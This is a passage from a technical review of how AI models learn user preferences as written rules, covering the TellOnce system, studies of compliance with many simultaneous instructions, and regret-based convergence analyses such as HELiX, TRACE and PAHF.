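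For the rule "Keep status emails to three sentences", the validation examples might be a three-sentence status email, a seven-sentence one and a long email about a contract. A program could count the sentences, but the rule applies to only one kind of email, so TellOnce would use a model to check it. The rule about asking before deleting shared files needs a check before the deletion, because a later check could only report it.

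Many rules never get a check. In a test with 31 rules, the compiler correctly produced no checks for 19 because the available evidence could not show whether they had been followed. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its examples. Compliance with the remaining 23 rules would still depend on the agent. The checking model was fairly accurate. On 48 outputs under six rules, it raised two false alarms and missed one violation.

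### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole system on two sets of tasks. In ClawArena, agents answer questions and work on a set of files that changes as they go. The tasks from MemoryArena involve planning trips for groups of travellers. Three simulated users corrected the agents on some of the tasks, and the results come from the remaining tasks, with each system's memory frozen.

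The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem, a memory system that links stored information about the user in a graph, was the strongest competitor. The next three columns show results with TellOnce's rules but without parts of the system.

| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | With checks, before final repair | Full TellOnce |
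|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 36.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 44.1 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

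TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, only partly because of its checks. In five of the six rows, its rules beat PGMem even as a plain list in the prompt, so a large share of the improvement came from learning and wording the rules well. On ClawArena, checking and repair lowered violations by another 15 to 16 points with all three models. On MemoryArena, they lowered violations by at most 2.7 points, because the agents already followed the written rules on most questions.

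The agents performed the tasks about as well as before, scoring within about 1.6 points of the best competing method. In a separate test on coding tasks, rules learned from general feedback slightly improved the quality of the agent's first delivery, from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol.

Even with the full system, agents violated at least one preference on 34.7% to 68.8% of ClawArena questions. This measure is strict because a single violation counts against the whole question. The system may have failed to learn or select the relevant rule, lacked a check for it, or run out of repair attempts.

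The advantage of checking may be smaller than it looks. One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final results. If that model misreads a preference, the check and the score are likely to contain the same mistake, and the agent gets credit for following the misreading. The researchers also did not give the competing methods the same amount of computation. Finally, when compared with the recorded corrections of five real researchers, the simulation procedure predicted well when someone would object but identified the preference behind the objection only 67% of the time.

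### Compliance with many rules at once

High compliance with each rule can still leave few outputs that obey all of them. If a model obeys each of 20 rules 96% of the time, and its failures are independent, it obeys all 20 with probability

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44.

More than half of its outputs would then break something. The next table shows how quickly this effect grows.

| Compliance with each rule | All of 5 rules | All of 10 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 50 rules |
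|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 96% | 82% | 66% | 44% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

Only rules that apply to the task count. A user may have 50 rules, but if four of them concern status emails, a model that follows each rule 96% of the time will follow all four in 85% of those emails.

Several studies tested what happens as the number of rules grows. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) randomly combined up to 20 instructions, such as "use at most 50 words" and "name at least two sources". *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used up to 12, some of them puzzles such as writing without a certain letter. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, used 10 to 160 instructions, most of which required or banned a single word. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) had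 an older model, GPT-4o mini, replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of substitutions.

| Study | Models | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and Chattaraj | 3 | Share of instructions obeyed | About 96% with one instruction, 20% to 60% with twenty |
| Vasileva | 15 | Share of responses that obey everything | Below 50% at seven constraints for the best model, at three or fewer for twelve models |
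| Eliav | 5 | Share of responses that obey everything | 59% to 94% with ten rules, 0% to 2% with eighty |
| Kutomanov | 1 | Share of replacements that are right | 95% with 37 or 38 substitutions |

These results look inconsistent because the studies measured different things. A model that follows 60% of 20 instructions on average will almost never follow all 20 in one response. Kutomanov's 95% is higher, but his tests averaged about 217 replacements per request, so each text would contain about 11 mistakes.

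The rules also differed in difficulty. Even when given a single constraint, Vasileva's models satisfied it only about 71% of the time on average. Eliav's rules were easy enough that Claude Sonnet 5 followed ten of them perfectly in 94% of responses.

Some of Anand and Chattaraj's instructions were incompatible, such as writing at most 50 words and writing at least 150. They drew their lists from a pool of only 22 instructions, so a list of 20 contained most of the incompatible pairs. Based on their catalogue of these pairs, even a perfect model would have to break two to four of the 20 instructions, so the highest possible score is between 80% and 90%.

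The model and the task matter too. With 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% and GPT-5-mini 20% when giving advice, but both followed about 44% when writing code. The scoring method can make an even larger difference. Kutomanov cites an earlier study with ten instructions in which a model judged 66% of responses fully compliant, while a program checking the same requirements found only 21%.

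Vasileva's conclusion that models break down beyond five or six constraints therefore does not hold generally. Even in her results, full compliance fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between one and three for the rest. To find out how many rules its assistant can handle, a team has to test its own rules on its own tasks.

### Compounding and interference

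The calculation with 20 rules assumes that each rule is as easy to follow in a long list as on its own. In that case, full compliance falls only because there are more chances to fail, an effect known as compounding. Interference is a separate effect, in which one rule makes the model less likely to obey another.

Suppose the user with the three-sentence limit also wants every status email to mention the budget, the next deadline, any risks and who did the work. Each rule is easy to follow alone, but together they are hard to satisfy in three sentences. She has to decide which information can be left out or allow a longer email, because more reminders won't solve the problem.

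To find interference, Anand and Chattaraj tested instructions alone and in pairs, and calculated

interaction = P(both obeyed) − P(first obeyed) × P(second obeyed).

The result is zero if the two instructions don't affect each other and negative if they interfere. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always obeyed "exactly five bullets" and "include an assumptions section" when it received them separately, but never obeyed both when it received them together, although a response could satisfy both. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 were logically impossible, and the model did significantly worse than expected on another 26, or 12% of the pairs it could have satisfied. The 12% figure is uncertain because it falls outside the paper's confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%.

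One instruction can interfere with many others. GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to reply in JSON, a data format that software can read, and in doing so broke four of its seven other instructions, including one to end with a summary line.

Vasileva found little interference of this kind. She measured whether pairs of constraints tended to fail in the same responses, and the average correlation was 0.067. The strongest correlations involved constraints that depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. However, she had removed incompatible combinations before testing, which meant rejecting about 98% of the combinations with 12 constraints. Her result is a good guide to a rule set that someone has checked for contradictions, while Anand and Chattaraj's better reflects one that has grown without checks.

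Contradictions also don't explain which models do worst. GPT-5-mini had the fewest interfering pairs of Anand and Chattaraj's three models but lost the most compliance as the list grew. This suggests a more general effect, in which every additional rule makes all of them slightly harder to follow. Vasileva's figures show it clearly. Average compliance with each of k constraints was close to

72% × 0.922^(k−1),

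so it fell from 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight. (Multiplying that average by itself eight times would predict full compliance in less than 0.1% of responses. The real figure was 5.7%, probably because the average mixes strong and weak models and the strong ones produced most of the fully compliant responses.)

Eliav's results support the same conclusion. When given ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all of them in 94% of responses, which corresponds to about 99.4% compliance with each rule if failures are independent. At that rate, it should have obeyed all 40 rules in 77% of responses, but it did so in only 24%. Harder rules don't explain the gap, because the longer lists contained a larger proportion of easy ones.

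### The layout of the instruction file

Longer lists reduce compliance, so the length and order of an instruction file may also matter. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The file included a rule that the agent must begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, the agent never wrote the comment.

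In the main experiment, compliance stayed between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, whether the rule came first or last, and whether the instructions were in one file or several. Adding a second file that contradicted the rule, by telling the agent not to put such comments inside functions, made no difference either. The evidence of no effect is strongest for length and the contradicting instruction. For the rule's position and the number of files, the study could have missed differences of up to about six percentage points.

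This is consistent with the studies of long rule lists, because McMillan measured compliance with only one rule, and agents may have broken more of the others as the file grew. The measured rule was trivial, yet agents ignored it about a third of the time.

The task made much more difference. Compliance was 84% when the agent built a new button and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also declined during a session. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average for each further function the agent wrote. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data, and it was not steady or present in every task. Still, it suggests that a reminder partway through a long job may help more than moving a rule to the top of the file.

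Other studies did find effects of position, but these varied between models. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 20 constraints typical of business writing and reported biases towards both early and late ones. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. Formatting the rules with headings and bullets instead of plain text made little difference. An arrangement that works for one model may therefore fail when the provider replaces that model.

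Repeating the rules looks more promising than rearranging them. Kutomanov describes an earlier test with conversations of up to 20 turns, in which repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models tested are now old, but the method requires only a slightly longer prompt.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares five ways to improve compliance. The figures for selection, checks and repair are reductions in violations reported by Zhou and colleagues, while those for merging are increases in compliance reported by Anand and Chattaraj.

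| Remedy | Measured effect, in percentage points | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model only the relevant rules | 1.0 to 4.8 | At least one model call per user message, partly offset by a shorter prompt |
| Merge the rules by rewriting them | 11.0 for GPT-5-mini, 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reliable change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One model call after each update |
| Reorder the file | No reliable gain | Almost none |
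| Check the work while it is under way | 11 to 13 on ClawArena, about 1 or less on MemoryArena | Model calls throughout the task |
| Repair the output before delivery | 2.1 to 5.2 on ClawArena, 0.2 to 1.5 on MemoryArena | A final check and up to three revisions |

Selecting which rules to put in the prompt has a small benefit, but the model can't follow a rule that is left out, and this risk grows with the number of rules. Zhou and colleagues' selector missed a fifth of the relevant rules when choosing from 497. A team with a few dozen short rules can reasonably put them all in the prompt, but a team with hundreds probably has to select.

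To merge rules, Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the whole list in one call. It grouped the instructions by type, combined those that overlapped and added a note on priority wherever two conflicted. With 20 instructions, the share that GPT-5-mini obeyed rose from 20% to 32%. Sorting the instructions into the same groups without rewriting them raised it by only one percentage point, so most of the gain came from the new wording. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorting alone reduced the share from 63% to 50%. Larger models from three companies gained little or nothing from the rewritten version. The researchers didn't compare it with a prompt written by a competent person.

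When the rewriting model merges rules that come from user feedback and adds a note on priority, it decides which of the user's preferences takes precedence, and the user may never find out. A merged rule is also harder to trace to the correction that produced it. A team that wants to merge rules for a small model should keep the original list as its record, make all updates there, and merge again after each one.

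Checking has the strongest evidence but is the most expensive option, and its benefit depends on how often the agent breaks the rules without it. On MemoryArena, where the written rules already worked fairly well, the extra calls helped little. It makes sense to first measure how often the model follows plain written rules, then add checks for the ones it often breaks.

Asking the model to try harder does not work well. Vasileva had three models plan their answers before writing, but this did not consistently improve the results. When models reviewed their own answers, they could handle at most one or two more constraints. She also gave models five attempts and counted a success if any attempt obeyed every constraint. This raised the success rate by up to 24 points, less than half the gain expected from five independent attempts, because the models kept making the same mistakes. A request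 for revision should therefore specify which rule the model broke and where, as TellOnce's requests do.

An ordinary program should check whether the model follows a rule wherever it can, since it takes very little computing power and gives the same result for the same input. For a rule like "ask before deleting files in the shared folder", the team can also withdraw the agent's permission to delete anything there until the user approves. The agent then can't delete those files without approval, even if it ignores the rule.

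## Convergence when the user's preferences stay the same

If a user's preferences stay the same and each correction removes a fault for good, her corrections should become rarer until they almost stop. Whether a process is converging in this way depends on what one measures:

- The text of the rules has converged when feedback no longer leads to updates.
- The model's behaviour has converged when its outputs are about as good as those of an assistant that knew the user's preferences from the start.
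- The user's satisfaction has converged when she has no more complaints.

Each of these can happen without the others. The text stops changing if the user gives up complaining, even though the emails are still too long. The behaviour can be right while a model keeps rewording the rules. A user may be satisfied because she has lowered her expectations.

Whether a system appears to improve can depend on what is measured. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, built an assistant that learns which stored preferences to retrieve for each user. With simulated users working on mathematics and code, it completed about as many tasks as a strong competing system, but it required less effort from the users and fewer sessions timed out.

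### Different rules that fit the same corrections

Suppose the user who asked for three-sentence status emails has since accepted a long email to a client. That rules out a limit on all emails, but at least four rules still fit everything she has said and done. The table shows which of three different emails each rule would limit.

| Rule | Weekly status email to the team | One-off status email to the team that also asks for a decision | Quarterly status email to the board that only reports progress |
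|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep status emails to three sentences." | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| "Keep emails to the project team to three sentences." | Limit | Limit | No limit |
| "When an email only reports progress, keep it to three sentences." | Limit | No limit | Limit |
| "Keep regular weekly emails to three sentences." | Limit | No limit | No limit |

More weekly emails would not show which rule she meant, but the other two emails would, because each rule gives a different pair of answers for them. In general, telling n candidate rules apart takes at least log₂ n yes-or-no answers, and more if the tasks don't divide the candidates evenly.

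If the user never writes to the board or sends one-off emails, the assistant can behave perfectly without anyone learning which rule is right. The text of the rule then depends partly on chance, such as which wording the model proposed first.

### Regret

The usual way to measure convergence of behaviour is regret, the total loss over all rounds compared with an assistant that knew the user's preferences from the start. Let r(x, y) be how well output y suits the user for task x, on a scale from 0 to 1. If y_t is the model's output in round t and y*_t is the best possible output, then after T rounds

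Regret(T) = Σ [r(x_t, y*_t) − r(x_t, y_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

(Edit cost is a similar measure if one subtracts the edits that an assistant with the true preferences would still need.)

The average loss per round is Regret(T) / T. If an assistant fails completely in 5% of rounds forever, its regret is 0.05T and its average loss stays at 0.05. If regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than T), the average loss falls towards zero and the behaviour converges. The assistant can keep making mistakes and still converge. With a regret of √T, for example, the total loss rises from 10 after 100 rounds to 100 after 10,000, but the average falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

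### What feedback in words can guarantee

Theorists usually study learners that receive a score after each attempt. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analysed a learner that never sees a score and receives only comments. It considers a set of hypotheses, which are texts that each fully describe the problem. For an assistant, a hypothesis would be a description of what the user wants. The analysis makes three main assumptions:

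- The true description is in the set, and the learner can work out from any description how good each output would be.
- The learner has a "verifier", which compares a description with a comment on an output and returns a penalty between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning that they are consistent.
- Feedback is unbiased. A single comment may be misleading, but on average no description fits the comments better than the true one.

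Two descriptions count as equivalent if the verifier gives them the same penalty for every output and every comment. "At most three sentences" and "no more than three sentences" should be equivalent, so the learner doesn't have to choose between them.

The algorithm, HELiX, repeats these steps:

1. Keep every description that fits the feedback so far, with some allowance for noise.
2. If a single output is best under all the remaining descriptions, produce it.
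3. Otherwise, find the description and output that together promise the highest score, and try that output.

Step 2 lets the behaviour converge before the rule's text does. All four rules in the table above agree on the weekly email, so HELiX would write three sentences without determining which rule is right. Step 3 makes it explore. If the promising description is correct, the user gets a good output, and if it isn't, her feedback should help to eliminate it.

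How long convergence takes depends on how much the feedback reveals. Xu and colleagues measure this with the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest series of outputs in which the learner could still be seriously unsure about each new output after getting feedback on all the earlier ones. When the dimension is small, feedback on a few outputs is enough to tell how good the others are.

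Their example is a mathematical solution with L steps and |S| possible choices at each step. The solution scores 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table applies the same setup to a status email with four features (greeting, order, length and sign-off) and five options for each. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Feedback | Example | Dimension grows with | For the email |
|---|---|---|---|
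| Whether everything is right | "No, that's not it." | \|S\|^L | 625 |
| Where the first mistake is | "The greeting is wrong." | \|S\| × L | 20 |
| How to correct the first mistake | "Start with 'Hi all'." | L | 4 |
| The whole correct answer | She writes the email herself | 1 | 1 |

A thumbs-down corresponds to the first row, so an assistant that receives no other feedback may have to try hundreds of combinations. This is the best theoretical argument for asking users to say what is wrong. The last row is too optimistic for ordinary edits, because they are often incomplete.

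Xu and colleagues prove that, leaving out logarithmic factors in T, the regret of HELiX is at most proportional to

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of descriptions that differ in meaning. If the verifier's penalty is a squared error, T^(3/4) improves to √T. The next table shows what the two rates mean for the average loss, again ignoring constants.

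| Rounds | Regret grows as T^(3/4) | Regret grows as √T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Halving the average loss takes 16 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 4 times as many at the faster one. For a user who sends one status email a week, 10,000 rounds would take 192 years.

The factor √d can make the guarantee even weaker. The average loss cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Ignoring the other factors, the T^(3/4) bound falls below 1 only after d² rounds, which is 16 rounds for d = 4, 400 for d = 20 and about 390,000 for d = 625.

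However, these are upper limits, and learning can be much faster. If the user always corrects the first mistake in the email, an assistant that remembers her corrections needs at most four. The theory is more useful for comparing types of feedback than for predicting how many rounds a real assistant will need, especially since Xu and colleagues say the dimension cannot be estimated directly for a language model.

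They also built a version of HELiX by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested it on the games Battleship and Minesweeper. It collected more reward than the same model choosing its next move directly. However, the prompts only approximate the algorithm's steps, and the researchers acknowledge that current models may not be able to propose descriptions that are both varied and faithful to the feedback.

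### Why learning needs structure

These guarantees depend on feedback about one output giving information about others. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) show what happens when it doesn't in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*. In their setting, a teacher looks at the learner's response and gives an instruction that the response would have suited. For example, if the learner writes a long status email, the teacher might reply, "This would be a good answer to 'write the monthly report'." The learner's score, which it never sees, is the probability that the teacher would describe its response with the original instruction.

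Suppose there are K possible responses and only two instructions, A and B. The teacher describes most responses as A or B with equal probability. One response is special, and the teacher describes it as A with probability

1/2 + √(K/T).

When the instruction is A, the learner should give the special response. But descriptions of one response reveal nothing about the others, so it has to try them all, many times each, to find a small difference in probability. Misra and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is at least one such case in which the regret is at least

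√(KT) / 8

with a probability of at least 9%. (The result holds when K is at least 22 and T at least about 430.) Expected regret grows at the same rate.

Because the bound grows with the square root of T, the average loss can still fall, but a large K means this takes too many rounds to be practical. The lower bound on the average loss drops below 0.01 only after about 156 rounds for every possible response. A million possible emails would require about 156 million rounds, and the actual number of possible emails is far larger.

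Misra and colleagues remove the dependence on K by assuming that a short list of d numbers, which the learner knows how to compute, captures everything relevant about a response. The probability of each instruction is then a weighted sum of these numbers, and the learner has to find the weights. Comments on one response therefore help it judge all the others, and regret grows roughly as √T, at a rate that depends on d but not on K.

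Written rules can provide this structure. A rule such as "Keep status emails to three sentences" excludes a huge number of possible emails at once, so the assistant doesn't need feedback on each one. The benefit disappears if no manageable set of candidate rules can express what the user wants.

### Testing each hidden requirement

In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) use this structure directly. They assume that the user has K hidden requirements, which belong to a known list of H candidates. Each piece of feedback is evidence about one or more of them. Their algorithm, TRACE, starts with no requirements and builds up a set:

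1. Propose one candidate requirement to add to the set.
2. Generate an output that meets every requirement in the set as well as the candidate, and show it to the user.
3. If her feedback contradicts anything the output was meant to satisfy, reject the candidate.
4. If several such outputs pass without a contradiction, add the candidate for good.

The possible sets of requirements form a tree in which each branch adds one requirement. Suppose TRACE is testing a three-sentence limit and shows the user a short status email. If she replies "You cut too much," she contradicts the limit. If she replies "Mention the budget," she doesn't contradict it, but she suggests another requirement to test later. A system that added every requirement as soon as the user seemed to mention it would have no protection against misunderstanding her.

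One version of TRACE uses feedback only to detect contradictions, and picks candidates at random. The number of tests it needs grows roughly with H. Another version also tries to extract the missing requirement from the user's words. If it succeeds with probability p each time it gets informative feedback, the number of tests grows roughly with K/p. For three hidden requirements, p = 0.5 and a 5% risk of failure, the formulas give these limits:

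| Candidate requirements | Tests, picking at random | Tests, extracting requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 479 | 945 |
| 1,000 | 4,788 | 945 |

Extraction therefore improves the guarantee only when there are more than about 200 candidates. In practice, it helped with far fewer. In a code-breaking game with 60 candidates, the random version needed 51 tests on average and succeeded 74% of the time, while the extracting version needed 18 and succeeded 99% of the time.

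The guarantee for extraction requires every wrong candidate to be incompatible with the user's true requirements, and written rules often break this condition. The condition holds for the decade of a film, since a film from the 1980s cannot be from the 1990s. It fails for "begin status emails with a greeting" if the user doesn't care about greetings, because an email can have a greeting and still meet all her requirements. The random version's guarantee allows such harmless additions, so the behaviour can be right even though the rule set includes things she never asked for.

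Li and colleagues also guarantee only that the final output will probably meet all the requirements. They don't limit the regret along the way, and every test shows the user an output that may be bad. On a film recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time when allowed 20 lists of films and 86% when allowed 60, while the best prompting methods reached 42% and 48% respectively. Even 20 attempts would be too many for a user who wants one status email a week.

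The most useful result for someone running a rule-revision process is about misread feedback. Li and colleagues replaced some of the extracted film requirements with wrong ones and compared TRACE with methods that immediately adopted every extracted requirement.

| Share of requirements replaced | TRACE | Best method without tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

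Testing before adoption helped even when nobody had tampered with the feedback. But it depends on detecting contradictions reliably. An ordinary program did this in these tests. When a language model checked for contradictions instead, the share of runs in which the random version ever produced a successful list fell from 57% to 21%.

### Measured regret in a simpler task

These proofs concern algorithms that track every possibility still open, whereas most assistants put their notes about the user into a prompt. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) measured how well such assistants choose between "skills", meaning external tools such as flight-search services.

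They simulated 50 users for 500 rounds each and repeated this with three random seeds and three language models. There were 60 skills, six in each of ten subject areas. In 90% of the requests, the user didn't name a skill, and the assistant had to learn which one she preferred. In the other 10%, she named a skill that was not her usual choice. After each round, the assistant learned only whether it had chosen correctly.

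In one condition, each user always preferred the same skill in a given area. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, with accuracy measured on new requests after the 500 rounds.

| How the assistant chose | Errors in 500 rounds | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without any history | 376 | 24% |
| Language model, with the last five successes in the area in its prompt | 372 | 25% |
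| Language model, with every skill's success count in its prompt | 209 | 65% |
| Language model, with a statistical estimator's preferences in its prompt | 266 | 53% |
| Statistical estimator alone | 137 | 81% |
| Statistical estimator, unless the language model found a named skill in the request | 122 | 87% |

The estimator is a small program that predicts how likely each skill is to succeed and adds a bonus for skills it has rarely tried. Gan and colleagues report that errors accumulated almost linearly for both assistants whose prompts included records of past choices. The one with full success counts learned something but was far from converging. It was wrong in 42% of rounds on average and still wrong on 35% of requests at the end, after about 50 rounds in each subject area.

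In the other condition, users chose at random according to fixed probabilities. The researchers counted every error as regret, so even an assistant that knew those probabilities would have accumulated regret at a constant rate. Linear growth in regret therefore doesn't show that an assistant failed to learn here, but comparisons between assistants are still meaningful.

The study is only partly relevant to written rules. The user never explained her choices, though a single correction such as "always use Skyscanner for flights" could have made her preference clear. The estimator also had an advantage because the requests contained no clues about her preference. When the researchers rewrote every request that named no skill to describe what the right skill could do, a language model without any history reached 93% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the estimator with the language model's check.

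Gan and colleagues also tested two kinds of written summary, a regularly revised "playbook" in the style of Zhang and colleagues' *Agentic Context Engineering* and a description of the user's habits. Neither did better than using no history. But this test used only users who chose at random, and a short text is a poor way to record six probabilities for each subject area. The researchers point out that both methods are meant for preferences about meaning and style.

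In a further test, Gan and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, the estimator's percentages and a strict rule to choose the skill with the highest percentage unless the request named another. The model broke this rule in 69% of the requests that named no skill. This is the access-compliance gap that Zhou and colleagues found in coding agents, and it can keep behaviour from converging.

### Assumptions that practical systems break

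The guarantees require feedback to be truthful, at least on average. Suppose a user writes "too long" whenever she dislikes an email, even if the real problem is its tone. The description "she wants shorter emails" then fits her feedback better than the true one, and more rounds make the assistant more confident in the mistake. Random errors do less damage, but they still slow learning. When Gan and colleagues reversed 20% of the right-or-wrong signals for users who chose at random, the best assistant's errors rose from 262 to 322.

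The theory also assumes that feedback arrives after every output. Gan and colleagues found that the same assistant made 306 errors when it received feedback in only half of the rounds. They removed feedback at random, which delays learning without misleading the assistant. Real users are more selective about what they correct. Someone who complains about long emails but silently adds missing deadlines herself may never teach the assistant to include them. Her silence can even count as approval, as in Hao and colleagues' system, which estimates the user's satisfaction from her next message and treats moving on without a correction as a good sign.

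A system must also identify preferences in the feedback accurately. In Hao and colleagues' system, the small model that extracts preferences found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct. They accepted this error rate because a later step filters out irrelevant preferences. If every extraction became a permanent rule, about 62% of the rules would be wrong.

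Finally, the model has to follow the rules it has learned. If it breaks a correct rule in 4% of the cases where the rule applies, and each failure adds a full point of regret, regret grows by at least 0.04 per round however good the rules become. After 10,000 rounds, these failures alone add 400 points, four times what the √T rate allows. Li and colleagues saw the same gap between learning rules and following them on a travel-planning task with 50 requests. TRACE identified all the user's requirements in 84% of cases with a small model and 86% with a stronger one, but only 16% of the small model's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of the stronger model's.

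## Convergence when preferences change or depend on the situation

Suppose the user with the three-sentence limit gets a new director, who reads her status emails and wants more detail. Her assistant keeps writing three sentences. After months of being right, the rule is now wrong, although nobody has edited it.

The user may be complaining because her preference has changed and she now wants a full page in every status email. Or her preference may depend on the situation, so that the director should get a page while the team still gets three sentences. The complaint is the same in both cases, but the assistant should replace the rule in the first case and split it into separate rules for the director and the team in the second.

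Choosing the wrong repair causes many more errors when situations alternate. Suppose she writes to the team every week and to the director once a month. An assistant that replaces its rule after every complaint gets each email to the director wrong, and then the next email to the team. It makes about 24 errors a year, compared with one for an assistant that splits the rule after the first complaint.

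### Why an assistant stops asking

Assistants usually ask a question when a request is unclear and nothing in their memory settles it. A stored rule removes the reason to ask, even if the rule is out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) calls an assistant that relies on an outdated rule "confidently wrong". Suppose an assistant's note lists Coke as a user's favourite drink, but she has switched to Sprite. When she asks for her favourite drink, the request seems clear, so the assistant brings a Coke. Without the note, it could tell that information was missing and would usually ask.

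The assistant could discover the change by asking a single question, but the outdated note keeps it from asking. The problem gets worse as notes accumulate, because fewer requests look unclear to the assistant.

### Asking first and revising afterwards

Liang and colleagues' method, PAHF, keeps a memory of short notes for each user and repeats three steps:

1. Ask before acting. The agent searches its notes for any that bear on the request. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks the user and stores her answer before doing anything else.
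2. Act. The agent chooses an action based on the request, the notes it found and any answer it has just received.
3. Revise after a correction. If the user objects to the result, a model decides whether her message contains personal information worth storing and condenses it into a note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model merges the two and overwrites the old text. Otherwise the agent adds a new note.

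In one of the paper's examples, the agent asks a user, Kate, what she likes to drink and stores "Coke". The next day she is sleepy, the agent brings Coke, and she replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. A day later it brings tea, but she has switched to coffee. The agent should add the tea preference to its stored note as an exception, but use the coffee preference to replace part of the note.

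One of PAHF's prompts uses the user's wording to distinguish a changed preference from one that depends on the situation. Phrases such as "used to like" or "no longer" count as a change, while "I like X when tired" counts as an added condition. A user who writes "Coffee, please" gives neither signal, so the assistant would have to ask which she means.

### How many errors to expect

Liang and colleagues count an error whenever the agent's action differs from the best one. Their analysis uses these symbols:

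- T is the number of rounds.
- K is the maximum number of times the user's preferences change during those rounds. Between changes, they stay fixed.
- γ is the share of rounds that are ambiguous, meaning that even the agent's best guess has at least some fixed probability of being wrong.
- k is the maximum number of questions the agent asks before acting in an ambiguous round.
- m is the number of possible answers to each question.

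Proposition 1 covers changes in preference when no round is ambiguous. If an agent never learns from corrections, its expected number of errors grows at least in proportion to T. An agent that updates its memory after the first error following each change makes at most K errors.

In the proof, a user's preferred action changes at a random round. Her requests look the same before and after the change, so the agent can't tell when to switch actions. Its best strategy is to switch halfway through, but it will still be wrong in about a quarter of the rounds on average.

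This argument applies to an agent that asks only in ambiguous rounds. An agent could also check from time to time whether an old rule still holds. With four changes in 1,000 rounds, checking every 20 rounds would take 50 questions, and the agent would make about 38 errors before the checks caught the changes. Learning from corrections requires no questions and leads to at most four errors. Periodic checks are a poor substitute for corrections, but they can catch a change that the user never complains about.

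Proposition 2 assumes that preferences stay fixed but some rounds are ambiguous. An agent that never asks questions makes a number of errors at least proportional to γT. If it asks up to k questions in each ambiguous round, the expected number of errors in those rounds is at most proportional to γT m^(−k), because each answer reduces the probability of a wrong action by at least a factor of m.

The theorem combines the two. It concerns dynamic regret, R_T, which compares the agent with one that knows the user's current preferences in every round, even immediately after a change. For an agent that asks before acting and revises after corrections, the expected regret is

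E[R_T] = O(K + γ T m^(−k)),

where O(…) means at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. With T = 1,000, K = 4, γ = 0.2, m = 3 and k = 2, the expression is

4 + 0.2 × 1,000 × 3^(−2) = 4 + 200/9 ≈ 26.

The agent would therefore make about 26 errors in 1,000 rounds, up to constants. The table shows how the error count depends on the number of questions.

| Questions per ambiguous round (k) | Errors from changes | Errors from ambiguity | Total errors | Total questions, at most |
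|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 200 | 204 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 67 | 71 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 400 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 600 |

The bound includes errors but not the effort of answering questions. Allowing a third question per round prevents about 15 errors but requires up to 200 more questions. Most users would probably rather correct one email than answer 13 questions to prevent the error.

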